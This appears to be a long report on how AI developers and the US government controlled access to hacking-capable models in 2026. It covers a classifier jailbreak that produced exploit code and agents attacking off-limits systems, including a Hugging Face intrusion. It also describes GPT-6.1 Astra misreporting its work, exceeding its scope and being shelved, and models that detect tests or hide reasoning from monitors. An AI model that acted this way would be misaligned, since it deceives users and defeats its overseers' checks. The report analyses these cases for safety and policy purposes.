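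OpenAI measured the difference with a set of requests for advanced help, such as chaining exploits together or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, answered 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95.0%. In one example, a user asked for a program to read a browser's stored cookies on a Mac without triggering the system's permission prompts, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber answered. A penetration tester might have a good reason to ask for this program, but a thief could use it too, so OpenAI has to rely on user checks and monitoring.

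The specialised model beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into exploits on one test, but did worse on a harder one under the standard limits, and its reports on flaws were sometimes too short. In August, approval mainly gave users fewer refusals rather than a more capable model. This is close to Anthropic's arrangement, since Anthropic says openly that Fable and Mythos are the same model.

Individuals and organisations doing authorised work can apply to either tier. OpenAI verifies their identity, requires legal declarations about how they will use the models, and monitors them. Since September, individual members have had to log in with a hardware security key, a small device, so that a stolen password alone is not enough to get in.

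### GPT-6 Cyber and the risk from the model itself

Checking users does not stop a model from attacking something its user never asked it to attack. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while working on a task in a test environment. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to keep to the targets a researcher has authorised, and built a test that drew on the incident. The test gives the model a difficult assignment and surrounds it with services that are easy to break into but off limits (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*).

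Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked systems outside its task in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions added, OpenAI saw no such attacks. The improvement is large, but OpenAI designed both the training and the test, and a model may behave differently in a client's real network. Approved customers had already been using GPT-5.6-Cyber, which would quite often have gone beyond its task if they had left out the instructions.

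OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for hacking, the top level in its safety framework and one level above GPT-5.6-Cyber. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, the general model GPT-6 Cyber came from, had received the same rating at its launch in September, when OpenAI also restricted some of its hacking abilities. In *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, Shao (2026) reported that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox and to build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. That was more than five times as many as in a similar study in July. Neither GPT-6 Cyber nor Astra could break into the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own tests.

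OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* invites security teams to apply for access, but OpenAI first gave the model to a small group of approved customers. By default, these customers' software can reach the model only from networks that OpenAI has approved.

### Picking members or checking applicants

Anthropic and OpenAI both argued that defenders had limited time before attackers obtained similar tools. Anthropic wanted to give its strongest model first to the few organisations whose software almost everyone depends on, and to widen access as its safeguards improved. OpenAI wanted to give access to as many defenders as it could verify. Its cybersecurity action plan put "Democratizing cyber defense" first among five aims, and in August it called wide access for defenders crucial despite the added risk of misuse.

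Anthropic's argument works best for flaws in shared software, while OpenAI's works better for flaws in a hospital's network or a bank's own programs, which no supplier can inspect on the owner's behalf. Both kinds of flaw matter, so a developer has reason to give selected suppliers access first and then let others apply.

Selecting partners was a faster way to start than taking applications, because Anthropic did not need application forms or a system to check them. Its first partners had been using Mythos Preview for weeks before the public announcement. But access expanded slowly, because Anthropic had to consider each organisation. Glasswing grew from about 50 members to about 200 in two months, and six months passed before other security teams could apply for a Mythos model. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of people in April, but to a weaker model, so the two companies were not taking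 the same risk.

Open application did not always bring quick access to the best model either. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber on 10 August and was still opening it to the rest of Daybreak Red on 5 November. Google gave its Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first. All three companies have started by releasing their strongest models to a limited group. Faster access also helps only those who can act on what they find. Outside experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* thought repairs were still the bottleneck.

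Letting organisations apply under published criteria is fairer than selecting them privately. A rejected firm can see what it lacked, and it can reapply to Anthropic after seven days. By contrast, a bank left out of Glasswing in April could only ask to be let in. But Anthropic's criteria favour organisations that already have certificates, public credits and paying clients. Even a highly skilled independent researcher cannot get Anthropic's permission to write exploits, whereas OpenAI accepts individuals in Daybreak Red.

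In both programmes the company still decides who gets access, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that access to models had become a source of advantage in the security industry, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. A security company that loses access could therefore lose business to a competitor that still has access.

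The risk of leaks rises with the number of members. If each organisation had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance each year of letting an outsider into its account, the yearly chance of at least one leak would be about 18% with 200 members and over 99% with 5,000. The real chances are unknown. Even a short list of members is weak protection without good account security. Glasswing had only about 50 members when outsiders reached Mythos Preview through a contractor on the day Anthropic announced it.

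Tiers limit how much an intruder gains. Someone who takes over a Defense Access account can get help analysing malware, but requests for exploits should still be blocked. Only small teams with stricter controls have the most dangerous permissions. Identity checks help less against an approved employee who misuses the model, since that person has already passed them. Both companies therefore monitor use, though they may only catch the misuse after the model has written the exploit.

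The burden on legitimate researchers is harder to measure, because neither company counts the work that researchers abandon. Some have to wait more than two weeks, prepare evidence or give up the confidentiality of their requests. Even after vetting, users of GPT-5.5-Cyber complained of repeated refusals, and OpenAI later found that the model answered only 57.3% of its advanced test requests. Anthropic also warns approved users that its filters may block work their tier allows.

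Cost can also be an obstacle, especially for hospitals and volunteer projects. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced on 3 September, committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services. Anthropic offered $35 million in credits to groups securing open-source software. OpenAI's commitment covers much more than model use, and neither offer helps researchers who cannot meet the conditions for access.

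## The US government intervenes in who gets access, April to summer 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own rules for vetting users, but from April 2026 the US government also influenced who could use their strongest models. It first objected informally to Anthropic's plans for Mythos Preview. In June it used export control law to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

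### The April objection

At first the government mainly wanted access to Mythos Preview for itself. Dario Amodei met senior officials at the White House on 17 April, ten days after Anthropic announced the model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the administration was seeking wider access.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon was trying to stop using Anthropic's products. In March it had declared the company a supply chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries, after Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Other agencies tested Mythos Preview anyway, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, and the White House considered an executive action to help them work around the Pentagon's decision.

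On 29 April *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations to the roughly 50 that had access to Mythos. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials objected because they feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own work with the model. The National Security Agency was already using it. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, was among those who thought Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint".

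The fear of misuse had some basis, because outsiders had gained access to the model through a contractor the day it was announced. The worry about computing power concerned the government's interests as a customer. Acting on that worry would have protected the government's access by limiting access for companies waiting to check their own software.

The objection delayed the expansion by at most about a month. On 2 June, after what Anthropic described as several weeks of work with the government and others, the company added about 150 organisations, twice the number officials had opposed adding in April.

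### The order of 12 June

Also on 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. It directed federal agencies to create a voluntary framework for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to powerful models before wider release. Officials had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test of the order, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The US and UK governments helped test the model's safeguards before Anthropic released it on 9 June.

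Three days later, at 5:21pm Eastern Time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to have a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that evening. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) published the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The replies stopped at 9:59pm.

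The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It could have blocked connections from abroad, but it could not tell which users in the US were foreign citizens. Business accounts made the problem worse. If a US company had built Fable 5 into its engineers' tools, Anthropic would see requests from the company's account, but not whether each came from an American, a Canadian on a work visa or an automated program. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned customers in its guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, that they might need to control access through such tools themselves.

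### The legal basis

Export controls apply to technology in the form of information as well as to goods such as advanced chips. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. The department had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

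According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The department had some reason to fear that those services would want a model that could write exploits, but it applied the rule to every foreign national, including citizens of US allies. Mayer Brown found no precedent for that.

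It was also doubtful whether using a model online counts as an export. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

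Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers that the department might answer that giving foreign companies access might amount to handing over the technology, because they could use distillation. The essay finds this unconvincing because the rules exclude a similar case. Giving a foreigner in the United States the compiled version of a program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

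Rozenshtein argued that a control on the weights alone would have had a firmer legal basis but would not have affected ordinary users. It would mainly have shut out Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers the company might need to fix the safeguards.

Legion LegalTech, a US customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, challenged the order in court on 23 June. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped the case once access returned. The court therefore never ruled on the government's legal theory.

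### What Amazon found

The government acted on a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way to get past Fable 5's misuse classifiers with prompts that led the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Sacks, who had left the White House post by then, said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks also said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5.

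Anthropic replied that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. On 12 June it described the flaws as minor and already known. After two weeks of review, it gave more detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which acknowledged the exploit code. It reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older model.

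Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the report, and Amazon would not discuss the details. But Anthropic named the models it had compared, while officials gave the public little evidence for their more alarming account. Anthropic also said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". On this evidence, the bypass was real but gave attackers little that they could not get elsewhere.

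Officials knew less on 12 June. Fable 5 had been public for three days, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, and someone who gets past a filter in one way may find others. These were good reasons to investigate urgently and demand a fix, but weaker reasons to close a model that Anthropic had made available to hundreds of millions of people.

Accounts differ on whether the government tried a milder remedy first. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source said Anthropic never refused to fix anything. Another source said the company had dismissed the concerns. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.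 Much of both accounts could be true if Anthropic was willing to repair the filter but not to take the model offline first.

### How access returned

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from its licence requirement, along with foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. This allowed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies to use the model. About 200 firms had access to Mythos earlier that month, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Fatimah (2026) reported in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that the administration had not said how it would vet the organisations.

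Fable 5 stayed closed to everyone. The government worried that people would get past the model's filters, and anyone could sign up and try. The approved partners, by contrast, were known organisations with a reason to use the hacking abilities. As a result, people who used Fable 5 for ordinary work such as spreadsheets had to wait longer for access than partners who used the unfiltered model to write exploits.

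On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it no longer needed a licence for either model. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", as quoted in Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day, 1 July.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also interrupted more harmless coding and debugging, so ordinary users bore some of the cost. In addition, Anthropic undertook to:

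- give the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, and share its reports on attackers before publishing them
- provide staff and computing power for joint research and government testing
- help write a voluntary security and testing standard for the industry.

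Anthropic had already been doing some of this work with the government for nearly two years, so the government may not have needed the order to get it.

The government kept some influence over Mythos 5 after lifting the controls. As of 30 June, Anthropic had restored the model only to the approved US organisations and was still coordinating with officials on access for its other American and foreign partners. Since October, the government has also taken part in vetting for Specialized Access.

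Anthropic also started drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would consider how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. An agreed scale could have given both sides a better basis for discussion in June, but the companies drafting it have an interest in low scores for their own models.

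### The cost to defenders and foreign users

On 14 June more than a hundred security and technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the order. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), they wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said it also left less time to prepare before attackers made full use of such models.

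Anthropic had estimated that comparable models would be widespread within 6 to 12 months, so 18 days was roughly 5% to 10% of the defenders' head start. Organisations approved on 26 June lost two weeks. Defenders could still use Opus 4.8, which helped them find flaws but was a poor substitute when their work required exploits. Even a US-only service would have been awkward for American companies, because many of their engineers and security researchers are foreign nationals.

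Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). A contract can set compensation or a repair time for a technical failure, but a supplier cannot promise to ignore its own government. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models they might lose overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode with satellite navigation, where Europe built its own system, Galileo, partly because the United States could deny its allies access to GPS in a crisis.

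They expect the dependence to become more serious as the models improve, but they do not argue that the shutdown left other countries defenceless. Most successful break-ins still result from basic failings, such as unpatched systems, that defenders can correct without a frontier model.

In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis rejects the idea that the United States deliberately used a "kill switch" against Europe. Americans lost the models too, which supports Christakis's view. Foreign users still had reason to worry, because the Commerce Department made no exception for allies and chose only US organisations when it first restored access. Foreign customers learned that they could lose a model in an evening and have no say in when they got it back.

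### How the government treated OpenAI

OpenAI chose to restrict GPT-5.5-Cyber in the spring, but it wanted to sell GPT-5.6, a general model, widely. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 first to a small set of government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked a US developer to restrict a model before launch.

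OpenAI began the preview the next day. Quartz (2026) reported that the preview would start with 20 partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. OpenAI described this more mildly, as sharing names with the government and receiving feedback.

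| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the government did | Issued a binding order | Made a request |
| When | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who had access in the meantime | Nobody outside Anthropic for two weeks, then over 100 US organisations (Mythos 5 only) | A small group of approved partners |
| General access | Fable 5 on 1 July | 9 July |
| What the company changed | A new classifier and commitments to the government | "Many changes", which Altman did not describe |

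OpenAI therefore got gentler treatment, and none of its customers lost a model they were already using. But the request came less than two weeks after the government had shut down a competitor's models, so OpenAI had good reason to expect trouble if it refused. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) called the limited preview the best route to a wider release, but objected to such a process as a "long-term default". According to *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026), OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public after the government gave what the company called a green light.

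### Should the government pick the customers?

Altman accepted extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." Officials deciding whether to block a dangerous model need to know what it can do and how well its safeguards work. Choosing customers requires them to judge each organisation instead, which gives them far more opportunity to reward friends and punish critics.

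The government has relevant knowledge that companies lack, such as intelligence about which organisations foreign spies have infiltrated. It also answers to voters, whereas Anthropic answered to nobody outside the company when it picked its first partners. These arguments for government involvement would be stronger if officials had published their criteria or allowed rejected organisations to appeal. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, describing the result as an "informal" licensing regime with "no consistent rules". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, predicted that companies would compete for political favour instead of customers.

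The government's motives were harder to trust because of its quarrel with Anthropic. The digital rights group EFF argued that the administration had repeatedly singled the company out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking capabilities. None of this shows that the Commerce Department acted in bad faith. The department lifted the controls within three weeks, and OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with the government, also had to limit a release.

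The order may also have discouraged voluntary testing. Anthropic had let the government examine Fable 5 before launch and still lost the model three days after release. A legal expert told Bloomberg that other developers might ask why they should cooperate if officials could act so drastically on findings that the company considered wrong.

Few of those involved argued that the government should have no power to stop a release. Days before the order, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block models that independent assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argued that the United States lacked a trusted way to assess such risks and proportionate remedies for them. In Anthropic's case, for example, officials could have set a deadline for a better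 filter and shut down the model only if the company missed it.

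## GPT-6.1 Astra: a model held back for its behaviour

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. It withheld the model because of the model's own behaviour in tests, where it misreported what it had done and went beyond its assigned tasks. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview, and the US government had cut off Fable 5, because of what people might do with them.

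### What OpenAI disclosed

*The Wall Street Journal* broke the story, and OpenAI confirmed it later that day. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company held the model back because it showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond the original request without checking back for directions.

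*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Jain told the *Journal* the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. It fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on reporting its work to users. Reuters repeated the *Journal*'s account, and *The New York Times* also reported that the model had missed OpenAI's safety standards. All these reports rely on OpenAI's description of its own tests, so they do not corroborate one another.

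The *Journal* did not name the two evaluations, and OpenAI does not seem to have published the scores. OpenAI's system card website covers deployed systems, so a shelved model does not automatically get a system card.

The results of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, give some idea of the standard. OpenAI had launched that model on 3 September and called it its most aligned so far. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two tests of whether the model kept to its limits. In the first, an automated reviewer has just rejected an action the model tried to take. The model passes if it stops or looks for a safer alternative, and fails if it tries something similar again or gets around the reviewer. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around the reviewer. The second test gives the model very hard hacking exercises near systems that are off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, tried to reach those systems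 in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

GPT-6.1 Astra would have done worse than its predecessor if it had failed tests like these even occasionally, so the comparison alone does not show how badly it behaved. Jain's phrase "high levels of deception" suggests more than a rare lapse, but outsiders have no figures to check it against.

Even rare failures would have mattered in GPT-6.1 Astra, because people would have supervised it less. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model's biggest expected improvement was in handling tasks without human help. A user who hands over a day's work instead of approving each step has to rely largely on the agent's own account to know whether it strayed.

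### The two reviews

Seven weeks later, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI described its two safety reviews, one before staff use and one before release.

The first review mainly concerns behaviour, since staff will give the model access to the company's own systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) called this step a "blocking alignment evaluation", meaning a model that fails cannot be used internally. OpenAI then monitors the model as staff use it, which gives the second review evidence from real work.

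The second review covers misuse and misbehaviour at scale. A few hundred employees might never see a fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks, but it would occur 100 times a day if customers gave the model 10 million tasks a day.

In addition to containing models during research, OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞.

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public, but it is unclear whether the model had passed the first review and gone to staff. OpenAI may have tightened the procedure between September and November, but at least the blocking evaluation already existed by 3 September, when the card for GPT-6 Astra described it.

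It is also unclear whether OpenAI's safety framework required the decision. Its thresholds cover dangerous capabilities, and deception is not one of them. But OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking, and wrote in *Path to Astra* that a model at that level needed safeguards against its own unauthorised actions as well as misuse. GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to be a more capable version of GPT-6 Astra, so bad behaviour could have ruled out its release under the framework. Jain referred to the company's standards, which might mean the framework or something stricter.

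### Safety cases

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the day it confirmed the cancellation. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves.

OpenAI's own tests contradicted any claim that GPT-6.1 Astra stayed within its authorised scope. In a safety case for releasing the model, OpenAI could have argued instead that monitoring would catch it whenever it strayed, but would have had to show that the monitors worked even when the model misreported its actions.

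OpenAI probably had no full safety case for GPT-6.1 Astra. In September it called such cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework for them. By November it had added them to its process, alongside the two reviews. Safety cases make a decision easier to examine, but only for people with access to them. If a company judges its own safety case and keeps it private, the public still has to trust the company's judgement.

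### Pausing training and refusing a release

OpenAI also paused training twice in the same months. A training pause delays models still in development without affecting those already on sale, whereas a company that withholds one model from customers can continue training others.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI stopped | Why | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that GPT-6 Astra might reach "Critical" for hacking | Smaller runs resumed first; a large run restarted on 28 August |
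| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | Training resumed without live internet access |
| 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and exceeding its scope in tests | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explained the first pause. The company used the two weeks to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. It also began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI wrote that it needed to go beyond its existing safety framework. Sam Altman suggested that the models' capabilities were outpacing work on safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

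The run that restarted on 28 August was for "future versions of Astra" and may have produced GPT-6.1 Astra, though OpenAI did not name the version. If so, a model trained under the stricter requirements still failed its alignment tests within a month. The new requirements made the research environment more secure, which does not by itself make a model honest. They may also have helped OpenAI notice the problem.

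OpenAI cancelled the release during the second pause, but the cancellation and the pause had different causes. The pause also covered evaluation of the most capable models, so OpenAI had probably finished at least some of GPT-6.1 Astra's tests before 20 September.

OpenAI still released two cheaper models of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published for Terra on 26 October, lists several of the alignment tests OpenAI had used on GPT-6 Astra, including the one with the automated reviewer. *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026) says the *Journal* reported that OpenAI would investigate the shelved model's failures and use the same base model for further research.

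OpenAI later described pausing training and evaluation as a competitive sacrifice. In a post summarised in ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground to its rivals. They proposed that all developers show that their safeguards work before passing agreed limits, but did not define the first limit. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra put OpenAI at less of a disadvantage than it might have, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and a replacement arrived seven weeks later.

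### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to paying ChatGPT users and to developers. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI did not solve the behaviour problem with GPT-6.1 Astra by selling a weaker model. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking and "High" for AI self-improvement (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026).

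GPT-6.2 Astra may be a retrained version of the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had kept the base model, and seven weeks is a short time to train a replacement from scratch. This is a guess, and the public comparisons do not help test it, because they measure GPT-6.2 Astra against GPT-6 Astra rather than GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI's rules required a review before release, so the company must have judged the new model's behaviour acceptable. It is harder to establish that GPT-6.2 Astra passed the two evaluations its predecessor had failed. OpenAI had not publicly identified those evaluations in September, so the tests in the November system card may be different ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception", which, judging by its name, concerns whether a model is honest when something prevents it from finishing its task. The original card for GPT-6 Astra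 reported deception tests that used coding tasks and a broken search tool.

Passing the same tests would not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves well either. If OpenAI trained it to avoid the particular failures it had found, the model might do well in similar situations and still mislead users in others. Models can also recognise tests. The AI newsletter Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra was remarkably aware of being evaluated, which raised the concern that it behaved well in order to pass. Deception in a test shows that a model can deceive, so it is stronger evidence than good behaviour, which may only mean that the model noticed the test. OpenAI therefore had stronger evidence for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra than it could easily get for releasing GPT-6.2 Astra.

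OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) discusses this problem and divides the company's methods into three groups: fixed tests, monitoring during training and real use, and audits that deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring real work is useful because a model is less likely to treat it as a test, but the monitoring may find a problem only after the model has acted.

Early testers complained that GPT-6.2 Astra got stuck in loops, stopped before finishing and gave confusing answers. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*. These complaints are more about quality than safety. But if OpenAI changed the model shortly before launch, alignment results from an earlier version would not be fully informative about the released one.

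Outsiders could test GPT-6.2 Astra once it was on sale, but they could not measure how much it improved on GPT-6.1 Astra because they could not run the same tests on that model. OpenAI did not announce its first outside assessors working inside the company until 16 November, the day before the launch.

### Why selecting users does little here

OpenAI had restricted access to GPT-6 Astra according to who the user was. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model went first to organisations in the Daybreak programme, and that OpenAI reserved the model's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. This is a reasonable way to limit misuse, because an honest security firm is much less likely than a criminal to ask for an attack.

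Vetting users does not change how a model behaves when an honest user gives it a task. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to remove duplicate appointments from its booking system. The agent also deletes patient records that it classifies as out of date, then reports that it removed only duplicates. The hospital may not discover the loss for weeks. A background check would not have prevented this, because the staff had good intentions and followed the rules.

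Selected partners could even suffer more damage than ordinary customers if, like Glasswing's cloud providers, they run systems that many other people depend on.

Restricted access would still have had some benefits. Fewer users would have given the model fewer tasks, so it would have failed less often. Partners who knew about the fault could have kept the model away from important systems and checked its work, and they might have found failures that OpenAI's tests had missed. But this supervised trial would have been useful mainly for research, and the partners would have lost much of the advantage of a model designed to work alone.

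More direct remedies limit what the model can do. A customer can give an agent access to fewer files and tools, or require a person to approve any deletion or payment. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also introduced automatic monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions during a task and halt work that looks unauthorised. Users of ChatGPT and Codex may then have to review the action before the model continues. OpenAI warned that the monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

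OpenAI could have released GPT-6.1 Astra with these monitors, but it had written that they "cannot replace good alignment" as models become more capable. Monitors are also less reliable when a model is deceptive. Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra was already much harder to monitor than earlier models and could alter its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. A monitor can still detect which files an agent deletes, but it may need the agent's reasoning to determine whether the agent had good reason to delete them.

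Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra protected customers from its faults, but any staff who kept working with it still needed protection. Jain acknowledged this when explaining the cancellation, saying that OpenAI wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it".

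## Cryptographic weaknesses found by unreleased models, December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at both companies had discovered them in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government but kept the details from the public because nobody could fix the weaknesses quickly. Anthropic had earlier withheld Mythos Preview, but after maintainers fixed flaws that model had found, it published some of them.

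### What a mathematical weakness is

When a browser first connects to a bank's website, the two have no shared secret with which to encrypt their messages, so they use public-key cryptography. The bank publishes one key and keeps a related one private. The system is secure only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one in a reasonable time.

RSA, one of the oldest and most widely used cryptographic schemes, relies on the fact that multiplying two large primes is easy but factoring their product is very hard. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) explains how an attacker who could factor the product would get the private key. The public key consists of N, the product of two secret primes p and q, and a second number e. Anyone who knows p and q can calculate (p − 1)(q − 1) and use it to find the private number d, for which e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1).

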